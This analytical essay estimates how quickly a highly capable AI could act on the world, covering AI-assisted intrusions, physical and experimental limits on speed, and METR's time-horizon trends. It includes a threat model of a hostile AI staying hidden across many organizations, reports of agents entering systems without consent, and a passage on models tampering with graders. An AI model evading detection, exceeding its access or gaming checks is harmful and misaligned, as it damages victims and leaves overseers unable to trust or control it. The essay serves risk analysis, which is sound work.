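These incidents show that agents can get into real organizations' systems without anyone telling them to. The Indian incidents are weaker evidence of exceptional skill, because CERT-In blamed ordinary security failings that human attackers also exploit. But CERT-In also concluded that AI found these weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than people do, as Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*.

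Criminals are also using AI agents deliberately. In September 2026 the security firm GreyNoise described a campaign, directed with AI, against organizations that used a particular printer-management program. The attackers got into at least 440 installations at 395 organizations in 48 countries, according to GreyNoise figures reported in Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*. They had full control of one American high school's network seven minutes after getting in, but they never gained that level of control at most of the victims GreyNoise identified.

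WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes three attacks on governments that autumn. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November, shut the system down and restored it three days later. An attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department forced some services offline. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November. The attackers caused disruption, but the accounts so far do not suggest that they kept control of any of these systems after officials responded.

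### Getting in and staying in

The printer campaign comes close to the weak claim about reach, since it affected hundreds of organizations in dozens of countries. Holding many systems for a long time is a different task, and it gets harder as the number grows. Suppose an intruder is hiding in 1,000 organizations, and each has only a 1 per cent chance of noticing it in a given month. If those chances are independent, the intruder has about one chance in 23,000 of going unnoticed all month. The first organization to notice can warn the others to look for the same signs.

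The weak point in this argument is the assumed 1 per cent chance that each organization notices the intruder. If a superintelligence reduced that chance to one in 100,000, it would have a 99 per cent chance of remaining hidden everywhere for a month. It could also use a different method in each place, so that one discovery would not expose the rest. No public test has measured how well AI systems hide from a skilled security team over months. The Indian cases show that some organizations notice nothing even when the intruder is a current model.

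Discovering an intrusion may not be enough to end it. Attackers returned to Indian companies that had not completely cleaned up their systems, and did more damage the second time. But a determined victim has options that no remote intruder can block, such as unplugging the machines and rebuilding them from backups. These are expensive and slow, and a hospital or power company cannot stop working in the meantime.

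Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Over two weeks, AISI had several leading models search a test version of its own research platform for security flaws. The models found several flaws, including one in its cloud systems that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and AISI fixed them. Defenders have some advantages in this work because they can examine their own source code and test their systems openly. When a software maker repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the repair benefits.

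An attacker needs only one opening to get into a network, so the defender has to close them all. If a company has 200 possible ways in, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is only 13 per cent. But small improvements in defence have large effects. If AI helps the company raise the 99 per cent to 99.9, the chance that every way in is secure rises to 82 per cent. An attacker who gets in usually has many more steps to complete, and the defender may need to notice only one of them.

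Much therefore depends on how quickly organizations install security fixes. CERT-In found that attacks which used to take days from first entry to final damage now take a few hours, and the NCSC advises organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. Some cannot, because factories and hospitals often run equipment for decades after its maker has stopped issuing fixes. Better AI would probably give attackers the largest advantage against these organizations, even if well-run companies became harder to break into.

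## How quickly could such a system act on the world?

The Slammer worm infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest test network. How long an action takes depends on how far signals have to travel, how long the system needs to think, how much its copies have to coordinate, and how quickly the target can change.

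### Signal delay

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in empty space and about 200,000 in the glass fibres that carry most internet traffic. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a signal through fibre needs at least 100 milliseconds to get there, and a reply takes another 100. Real connections take longer because cables don't follow the shortest route and the equipment along the way adds delay. Laser links between satellites could cut the one-way time to roughly 75 milliseconds. A beam straight through the planet would take 42 milliseconds, but nobody has a practical way of sending one.

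A person hardly notices a wait of 200 milliseconds, but to a system that thinks a thousand times faster, it would be like waiting more than three minutes.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out what such delays would mean for "Jupiter brains", imaginary computers the size of a planet or larger. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so he calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays between its parts slowed it down. By the same reasoning, a mind a thousand times faster could extend over only 30 kilometres, or 20 if optical fibre connected its parts, about the width of a large city, and a mind a million times faster would have to fit inside a building.

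### Many copies or one mind

A worldwide system can therefore think quickly only if its parts act without waiting for one another. Sandberg notes that human brains already work a little like this. They are slow as a whole, but low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower high-level systems step in when necessary. He conjectures that a much larger mind could stay unified by having more of these levels. An AI system built this way would be more like a company with branches than a single mind, with local copies that react within milliseconds and a slower centre that sets their goals.

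Engineers who run databases in several countries already deal with delays between distant computers. Suppose a bank keeps a customer's balance on computers in London and Sydney, about 17,000 kilometres apart. If the London computer checks with Sydney before each payment, every payment takes at least 170 milliseconds. If it pays at once and updates Sydney afterwards, the customer could withdraw the same money in both cities. The computer scientist Daniel Abadi described this trade-off between consistency and latency in 2012. If a cable breaks and cuts the connection, each computer has to refuse payments or risk its balance no longer matching the other's.

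Copies of an AI system would face the same choice whenever their actions depended on each other. They could avoid many of the waits by dividing up the work beforehand. They could also start a planned action at the same moment all over the world, because clocks set by satellite agree to within about a microsecond. Signal delay would therefore slow a worldwide system's reactions to news but would not make its planned actions less precise. Even 50 rounds of consultation between opposite sides of the Earth could take only about ten seconds, so signal delay does not refute the weak claim about speed.

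Running more copies of a system does not necessarily improve its decisions. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) points out that adding individuals to a society of machines leaves each of them as intelligent as before. A larger society may produce more inventions a year, but he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

### Thinking time

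For the systems of 2026, generating a command usually takes longer than sending it. Leading models typically write roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second, while a person speaks three or four. At 100 tokens a second, a short command of 50 tokens takes half a second, more than twice as long as a signal's round trip to the far side of the Earth. Models can run much faster on special hardware. In 2025 the chip company Cerebras ran one of OpenAI's open-weight models at about 3,000 tokens a second.

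Hard problems need many more tokens. A chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long takes about 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second, and running extra copies of the model can't shorten it if each step depends on the one before. Agents also have to wait for the programs they run.

A system can avoid some of these waits by preparing for events it expects. Trading firms, for example, write small programs that react to price changes within microseconds. But such a program can't work out how to respond to events its author did not foresee.

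### Faster thinking and better thinking

Hutter distinguishes faster thinking from better thinking by imagining a simulated world with intelligent inhabitants. If the computer runs the inhabitants and their surroundings at twice the speed, nobody inside notices or becomes more intelligent. The world outside seems slower to them. If the computer speeds up only the inhabitants, they have more time to think about each thing they observe, and their decisions should improve. But they also receive less new information per hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

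The benefit of speed also depends on the task. A perfect player of noughts and crosses gains nothing from thinking faster, but a chess program with more computing time can search further ahead and usually plays better. Hutter adds that many algorithms for more complicated situations stop improving before they reach the best possible result, however much computing power they get.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats the computer scientist Toby Walsh's example that no matter how fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess. The example shows that speed cannot make up for a missing ability. It is less relevant to systems that can already prove theorems, because extra time often leads them to better answers. An expert who spends a thousand hours on a question instead of one will usually answer it better, provided thinking can settle it.

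### When the world has to respond

Many questions require experiments as well as thought. Suppose that AI can make a share p of a project s times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, that share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument, now called Amdahl's law, in 1967 about computers with many processors. If AI does 90 per cent of a project a thousand times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of the original time, so it is only 9.9 times as fast.

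| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Thinking can be a small share of the time a project takes, as Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows. Moderna settled the vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of 342. Most of the time went on making doses, giving volunteers two injections four weeks apart, and waiting for enough of them to catch the virus.

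But the whole project was also about ten times as fast as usual, since a new vaccine commonly takes ten years or more. Companies ran stages of testing at the same time, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Earlier research had also shown which part of the virus to target. Reorganizing the work can therefore greatly shorten some waits that seem fixed, but finding out whether protection lasts for a year still takes at least a year.

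Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, roughly estimates that for ordinary drugs, making a molecule takes days to weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks to months, clinical trials take years, and observing long-term effects takes decades. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and six of those years are spent waiting on such steps. If AI made everything else a thousand times faster, the drug would still take about six years.

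### How much more intelligence would help

Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production, which they call its marginal return. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence. He expects five things to limit what more of it can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and human choices, and the laws of physics.

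He guesses that very capable AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks it would be wrong to expect it to transform the world within seconds or days, or to add very little. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, and that a few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. This suggests to him that a shortage of skill holds biology back more than slow experiments do. His best example is CRISPR, which is part of bacteria's immune systems. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes.

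CRISPR supports only part of Amodei's argument. Better thinkers might have realised much sooner that it could be used to edit genes, but no regulator approved a treatment based on it until 2023, 11 years after researchers published the editing method. Amodei's estimate is also for a whole field, which can progress faster by running more projects at once, even if each takes as long as before. To make a single project ten times faster, AI would have to shorten or avoid at least 90 per cent of the work and waiting. Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

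Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, thinks that experiments are a tighter limit. In his model, researchers choose hypotheses to test. With probability β, which stands for their intelligence, they choose the best available one, and otherwise they choose at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would succeed, the chance that the next test succeeds is

π = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose that r is 5 per cent, an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1, and a superintelligence has a β of 0.9. The researcher's tests then succeed 14.5 per cent of the time, and the superintelligence's succeed 90.5 per cent of the time. If a project needs ten successes in sequence and each test takes a month, the researcher will need about 69 months on average and the superintelligence about 11, while a system that always chose correctly would still need ten.

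Luuk simulated a more complicated version, in which some discoveries make others possible. The superintelligence finished about nine times sooner than the ordinary researcher in both a digital and a physical field. But a large advantage over people need not mean fast progress. The superintelligence needed 10.5 units of time in the digital field and 979 in the physical field, where each test took a hundred times as long.

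In Luuk's model, the advantage also cannot exceed the ratio of the two values of β, which is nine here. This ceiling is less informative than it looks, because Luuk chose both values and nobody has measured β for people. If the weaker researcher's β were 0.009, the ceiling would be 100. The ten-month minimum does not depend on those choices, but it does depend on the assumption that intelligence cannot make a test any shorter, which Luuk calls the model's strongest commitment.

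### Ways to shorten the waits

Laboratories can run tests in parallel. If a laboratory in the ten-month example tested 60 hypotheses at once, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success each month even if it chose them at random, so it would need little intelligence. The ten discoveries would still take at least ten months, because each has to be made before the next round of tests can begin. If they did not depend on one another, the laboratory would average three successes a month and could make all ten in about four months. Luuk and Amodei disagree in large part because Luuk emphasizes discoveries that build on earlier ones, whereas Amodei thinks that many major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent.

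Simulation can replace some experiments, but only after people have checked it against real ones. After 1992 the United States maintained its nuclear weapons for decades without exploding any, partly by simulating explosions. It could rely on the simulations because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests. No simulation of the human body is comparably reliable. Amodei hopes AI will help develop simulations and cell and animal experiments that predict more accurately what a drug will do in people.

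Better instruments can also shorten each test. The Human Genome Project took 13 years to read a human genome, and a modern machine can do it in about a day. Luuk points out that researchers have to build and check a new instrument before they can trust it, but he accepts that later tests could then be much faster and that his simulation omits this speedup. His limit is therefore more convincing for the first months after a superintelligence appears than for the following decades.

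Clinical trials could need fewer patients if AI designed more effective drugs. Amodei says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a very large trial to distinguish its effect from chance. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But a smaller trial mainly saves time on recruiting patients, and researchers studying a slow disease would still have to wait for it to progress.

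### How quickly people adopt new technology

A new drug or program has little effect until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to decide to use them, and that use has to spread through the economy. Each stage limits how fast this can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, but their argument about speed doesn't depend on that.

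Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect the argument to hold even if AI systems start to improve themselves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a better model does not rewire a hospital or change the rules on who may prescribe drugs.

The history of electricity suggests that a new technology can take decades to have its full effect. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories to put a separate motor on each machine. AI seems to be following a similar course so far. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, 89 per cent of organizations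 used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 46 per cent had got beyond the pilot stage (The Tribune, *AI growth outpacing infrastructure, organisational change, creating new bottlenecks*). A PwC workforce survey found that only 14 per cent used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents (Business Standard, *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*).

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the surveys, which measure how people use present tools. An AI system that could do a person's entire job might require less reorganization than one that helps with parts of it, and new companies could build their work around AI from the start. Adoption also limits only actions that need other people's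 cooperation, and an intruder does not need its victims to adopt anything. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence about how fast a hostile system could do damage, although it is good evidence about AI's effects on the economy.

### Finance and software

Action can be much faster when everything it affects is digital. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. US regulators reported that an investment company had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The program sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs then began trading the same contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the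 high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones share index was about 9 per cent below its close on the previous day. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover. Some shares had sold for a cent, and the stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Experts agree that automated trading made the fall much faster, though they still disagree about how much the selling program contributed.

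The flash crash shows that programs far simpler than today's AI can have very large effects within minutes. The exchanges had already given these programs permission to trade, so they didn't have to break in. People could undo some of the damage because a share sale took three days to become final. A cryptocurrency transfer becomes practically irreversible within an hour, and often much sooner, which leaves less time to correct a mistake or stop a theft.

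Software development has short waits too, since a programmer or an AI agent can often test a change within seconds and try another if it fails. AI research is partly an exception, because training a large model can take months. Luuk accepts that the argument about slow experiments is weakest in digital fields, such as hacking and the manipulation of financial systems. He thinks the main protection there is to require approval from someone outside the system before important actions.

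Such approvals slow a fast system proportionally more than a slow one. In Luuk's digital simulation, adding ten steps that required authorization made the superintelligence take almost five times as long, while the ordinary researcher took only 1.6 times as long, because the superintelligence wasted so little time without them. It still finished almost three times as fast as the researcher. Luuk warns that companies have a commercial incentive to remove these approvals, since they also delay useful work.

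## What do the measured trends in AI ability show?

The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. On METR's tests, the leading model's horizon rose from less than four minutes in March 2023 to roughly 16 hours in spring 2026.

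### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's test suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which can be scored automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

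METR then connects a model to tools and runs it six times on each task. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the model takes, and the model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

To find that point, METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task of length t, the curve has the form

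ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. More capable models generally have a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. At 50 per cent the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80 per cent the odds are 4, whose logarithm is about 1.39, so

80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(1.39/β)

When β is small, the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.41, so the odds of success fall by a third with each doubling of task length. On the same curve, the model would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and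 33% of 16-hour tasks. The 99% horizon would be about seven seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that reliability is the main problem with generative AI. Reliability matters less for work where a program can check the result and a failure does little harm, because the user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, an agent would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

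But agents often fail the same tasks every time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group, so they could raise its success rate to about two thirds at most.

### The series since GPT-4

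The figures in this table up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January release. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
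| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals get wider because METR no longer has enough hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite, so the upper end of its range is largely a guess. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

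METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent. It added that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as models master more of the task suite.

In January METR had replaced an older suite of 170 tasks. The change affected the estimated rate of growth as well as individual horizons:

| Models included | Doubling time, older suite | Doubling time, newer suite |
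|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The newer suite's figure for the whole period uses the older results for models before GPT-4. Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days. Both suites show faster growth since 2024, but the speed-up is larger on the newer one because its estimates are 35 to 57 per cent lower for GPT-4 versions and 55 per cent higher for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

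All these doubling times assume exponential growth. In its 2025 paper, METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises faster than an exponential, and both fitted much worse. METR does not fit an S-curve to the data, which would look exponential at first and then level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Until a slowdown appears in the data, small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. The good fit of an exponential is therefore not evidence against a ceiling.

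### Combining many benchmarks

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers more kinds of tasks by combining many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that also lets exam boards compare students who took different papers.

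The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 per cent on it. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if both share benchmarks with a third model.

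As of September 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150, and 13 months later GPT-6 Astra scored 167. A point has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as the drawback of combining so many benchmarks, whereas METR's scale uses hours of human work.

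Among the models that METR tested, a rise of five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, the same as METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the conversion comes from the same models' time horizons.

Most benchmarks in such indexes consist of tasks that are easy to check. The same limitation applies to METR's study of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the study found the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on its own benchmark index.

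### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published a new round of tests, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. METR added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite and others that are more open-ended. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review.

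The models did worse at work that requires judgment and gives no quick feedback. In one test, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers rated none of the designs as useful. The test is realistic because METR designs evaluations itself, so its staff know what they would use. The same skill matters in AI research more broadly, where someone has to decide what is worth measuring before anyone writes code.

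In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so any such test must rely on human judgment at some point. A model could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the people who set the standard as well as for reasoning badly, so this result is harder to interpret than the one on evaluation design.

AI models' judgment seems to be improving. A year ago, METR rated the best models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can evidently clear the bar without being something they would use. Two verbal ratings a year apart also aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

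Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models did poorly on open-ended tasks. The weak results fit the familiar gap between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on other tasks, but they don't show whether judgment is following the same curve a few years behind or improving more slowly.

### Errors in the human times

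A time horizon is only as accurate as the task lengths used to calculate it. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid measurements of how long people took on 29 per cent of its 228 tasks, and used experts' estimates instead. The gap is larger among the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

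Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes METR for using a very small and biased sample of human testers, drawn from its own peers. If the testers were unusually fast or slow, METR's estimate of every task's length would be wrong. But if every estimate were wrong by the same factor, such as half the true length, every model's horizon would change by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

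*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty about human times in the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes tasks look easier than they are, and accounting for those failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

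If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, long tasks would seem shorter than they are for the average tester, and METR would have underestimated the recent growth in horizons. This error could change the estimated doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it.

### Is a doubling always the same size?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 AI systems by letting the relationship between human time and difficulty curve to fit the data. They fitted their models to four fifths of the data and predicted the rest, repeating this for each fifth. Their models predicted better than METR's method.

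An analysis of METR's task suite found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In the early part of the series, between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about four times, and three of those doublings were in the flat region. The rapid growth in those two years may therefore reflect a modest gain in ability.

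But the flat region can't explain the later growth, all of which was above 30 minutes. The horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months on average. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

### The choice of tasks

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for applying the trend to work in general. METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two. A suite built this way will tend to show rapid progress, because it contains few tasks on which AI is not improving.

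Horizons also vary greatly between fields. The same post reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The time a task takes humans doesn't always predict how hard it is for models. In a set of paid programming jobs that OpenAI tested, models did no better on cheap jobs than on expensive ones, although the price should roughly reflect how long a job takes. METR's author said he still did not know why.

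Companies could also train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' horizons. Solving two more of them would raise a model's success rate in that range by 14 percentage points. A developer could do this by collecting practice problems in cybersecurity and machine learning, without making its model better at anything else.

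A related difficulty is that a model can sometimes cheat, getting a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that marks it. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. Counting a cheating run as a success may credit the model with an ability it lacks, but counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can noticeably change the horizon of a leading model.

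### Real work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at their own researchers' tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the benchmark trends are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from models' ECI scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated the horizon for real tasks more than a hundredfold. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

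Google's figure comes from a chart it released with Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the figure has grown. In the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

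These figures are enough for a rough check of Naam's. Suppose that the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's, although he adjusted OpenAI's data for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools. As he says, the 80% horizon has barely grown. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. Someone who needs a dependable agent and someone who can discard an agent's failures could therefore draw opposite conclusions about progress from the same data.

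The 80% estimates are less certain, because the curve has to extend well below the two-hour tasks where the data begin. The 80% horizon that METR measures also stopped rising for a while. Opus 4.5's was about the same as older models', but by Naam's account Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours a few months later. So seven months of slow growth at OpenAI are not much evidence that reliability has stopped improving.

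Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work comes from timing people under different conditions. METR's testers see each task for the first time, like a new employee or a freelancer, and an expert who knows the project can be much faster. Naam accepts that this difference may be as large as tenfold, which could reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold. The rest could reflect the messiness of real work. METR found that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

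Researchers also change what they ask of agents as the agents improve. OpenAI's September edition reports that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks than at the start of the year. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, the success rates would understate the agents' progress. The rates could also overstate that progress, because an AI system decided whether each task had succeeded and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes.

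In the first half of 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agent completed successfully. This helps to reconcile the low success rates with OpenAI's claim in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks of a few days, because OpenAI's definition of such an intern includes human direction.

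Results also differed greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run its models for users. Naam is right that a horizon from METR's suite is a poor estimate of the length of task an agent can be trusted with at work. OpenAI's data give less support to his claim that real ability is growing much more slowly. That claim holds for horizons measured at an 80 per cent success rate, but hardly at all for those measured at 50 per cent.

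### From 16 hours to a year of work

People often extend the trend to the point where AI could do a year's work in one task. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If the horizon starts at h hours and doubles every d months, it reaches 2,000 hours after

d × log₂(2,000 / h) months

From 16 hours this is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. At 3.6 months each, halfway between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, they would take 25 months. At seven months each, roughly the average since 2019, they would take 49. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, counting from April 2026 for METR's tests and from October for OpenAI's own work:

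| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success: 16 hours | 7.0 | 25 months (2028) | 49 months (2030) |
| METR's tests, 80% success: 4 hours | 9.0 | 32 months (2028) | 63 months (2031) |
| OpenAI's work, 50% success: 2.2 hours | 9.8 | 35 months (2029) | 69 months (2032) |
| OpenAI's work, 80% success: 16 minutes | 12.9 | 46 months (2030) | 90 months (2034) |

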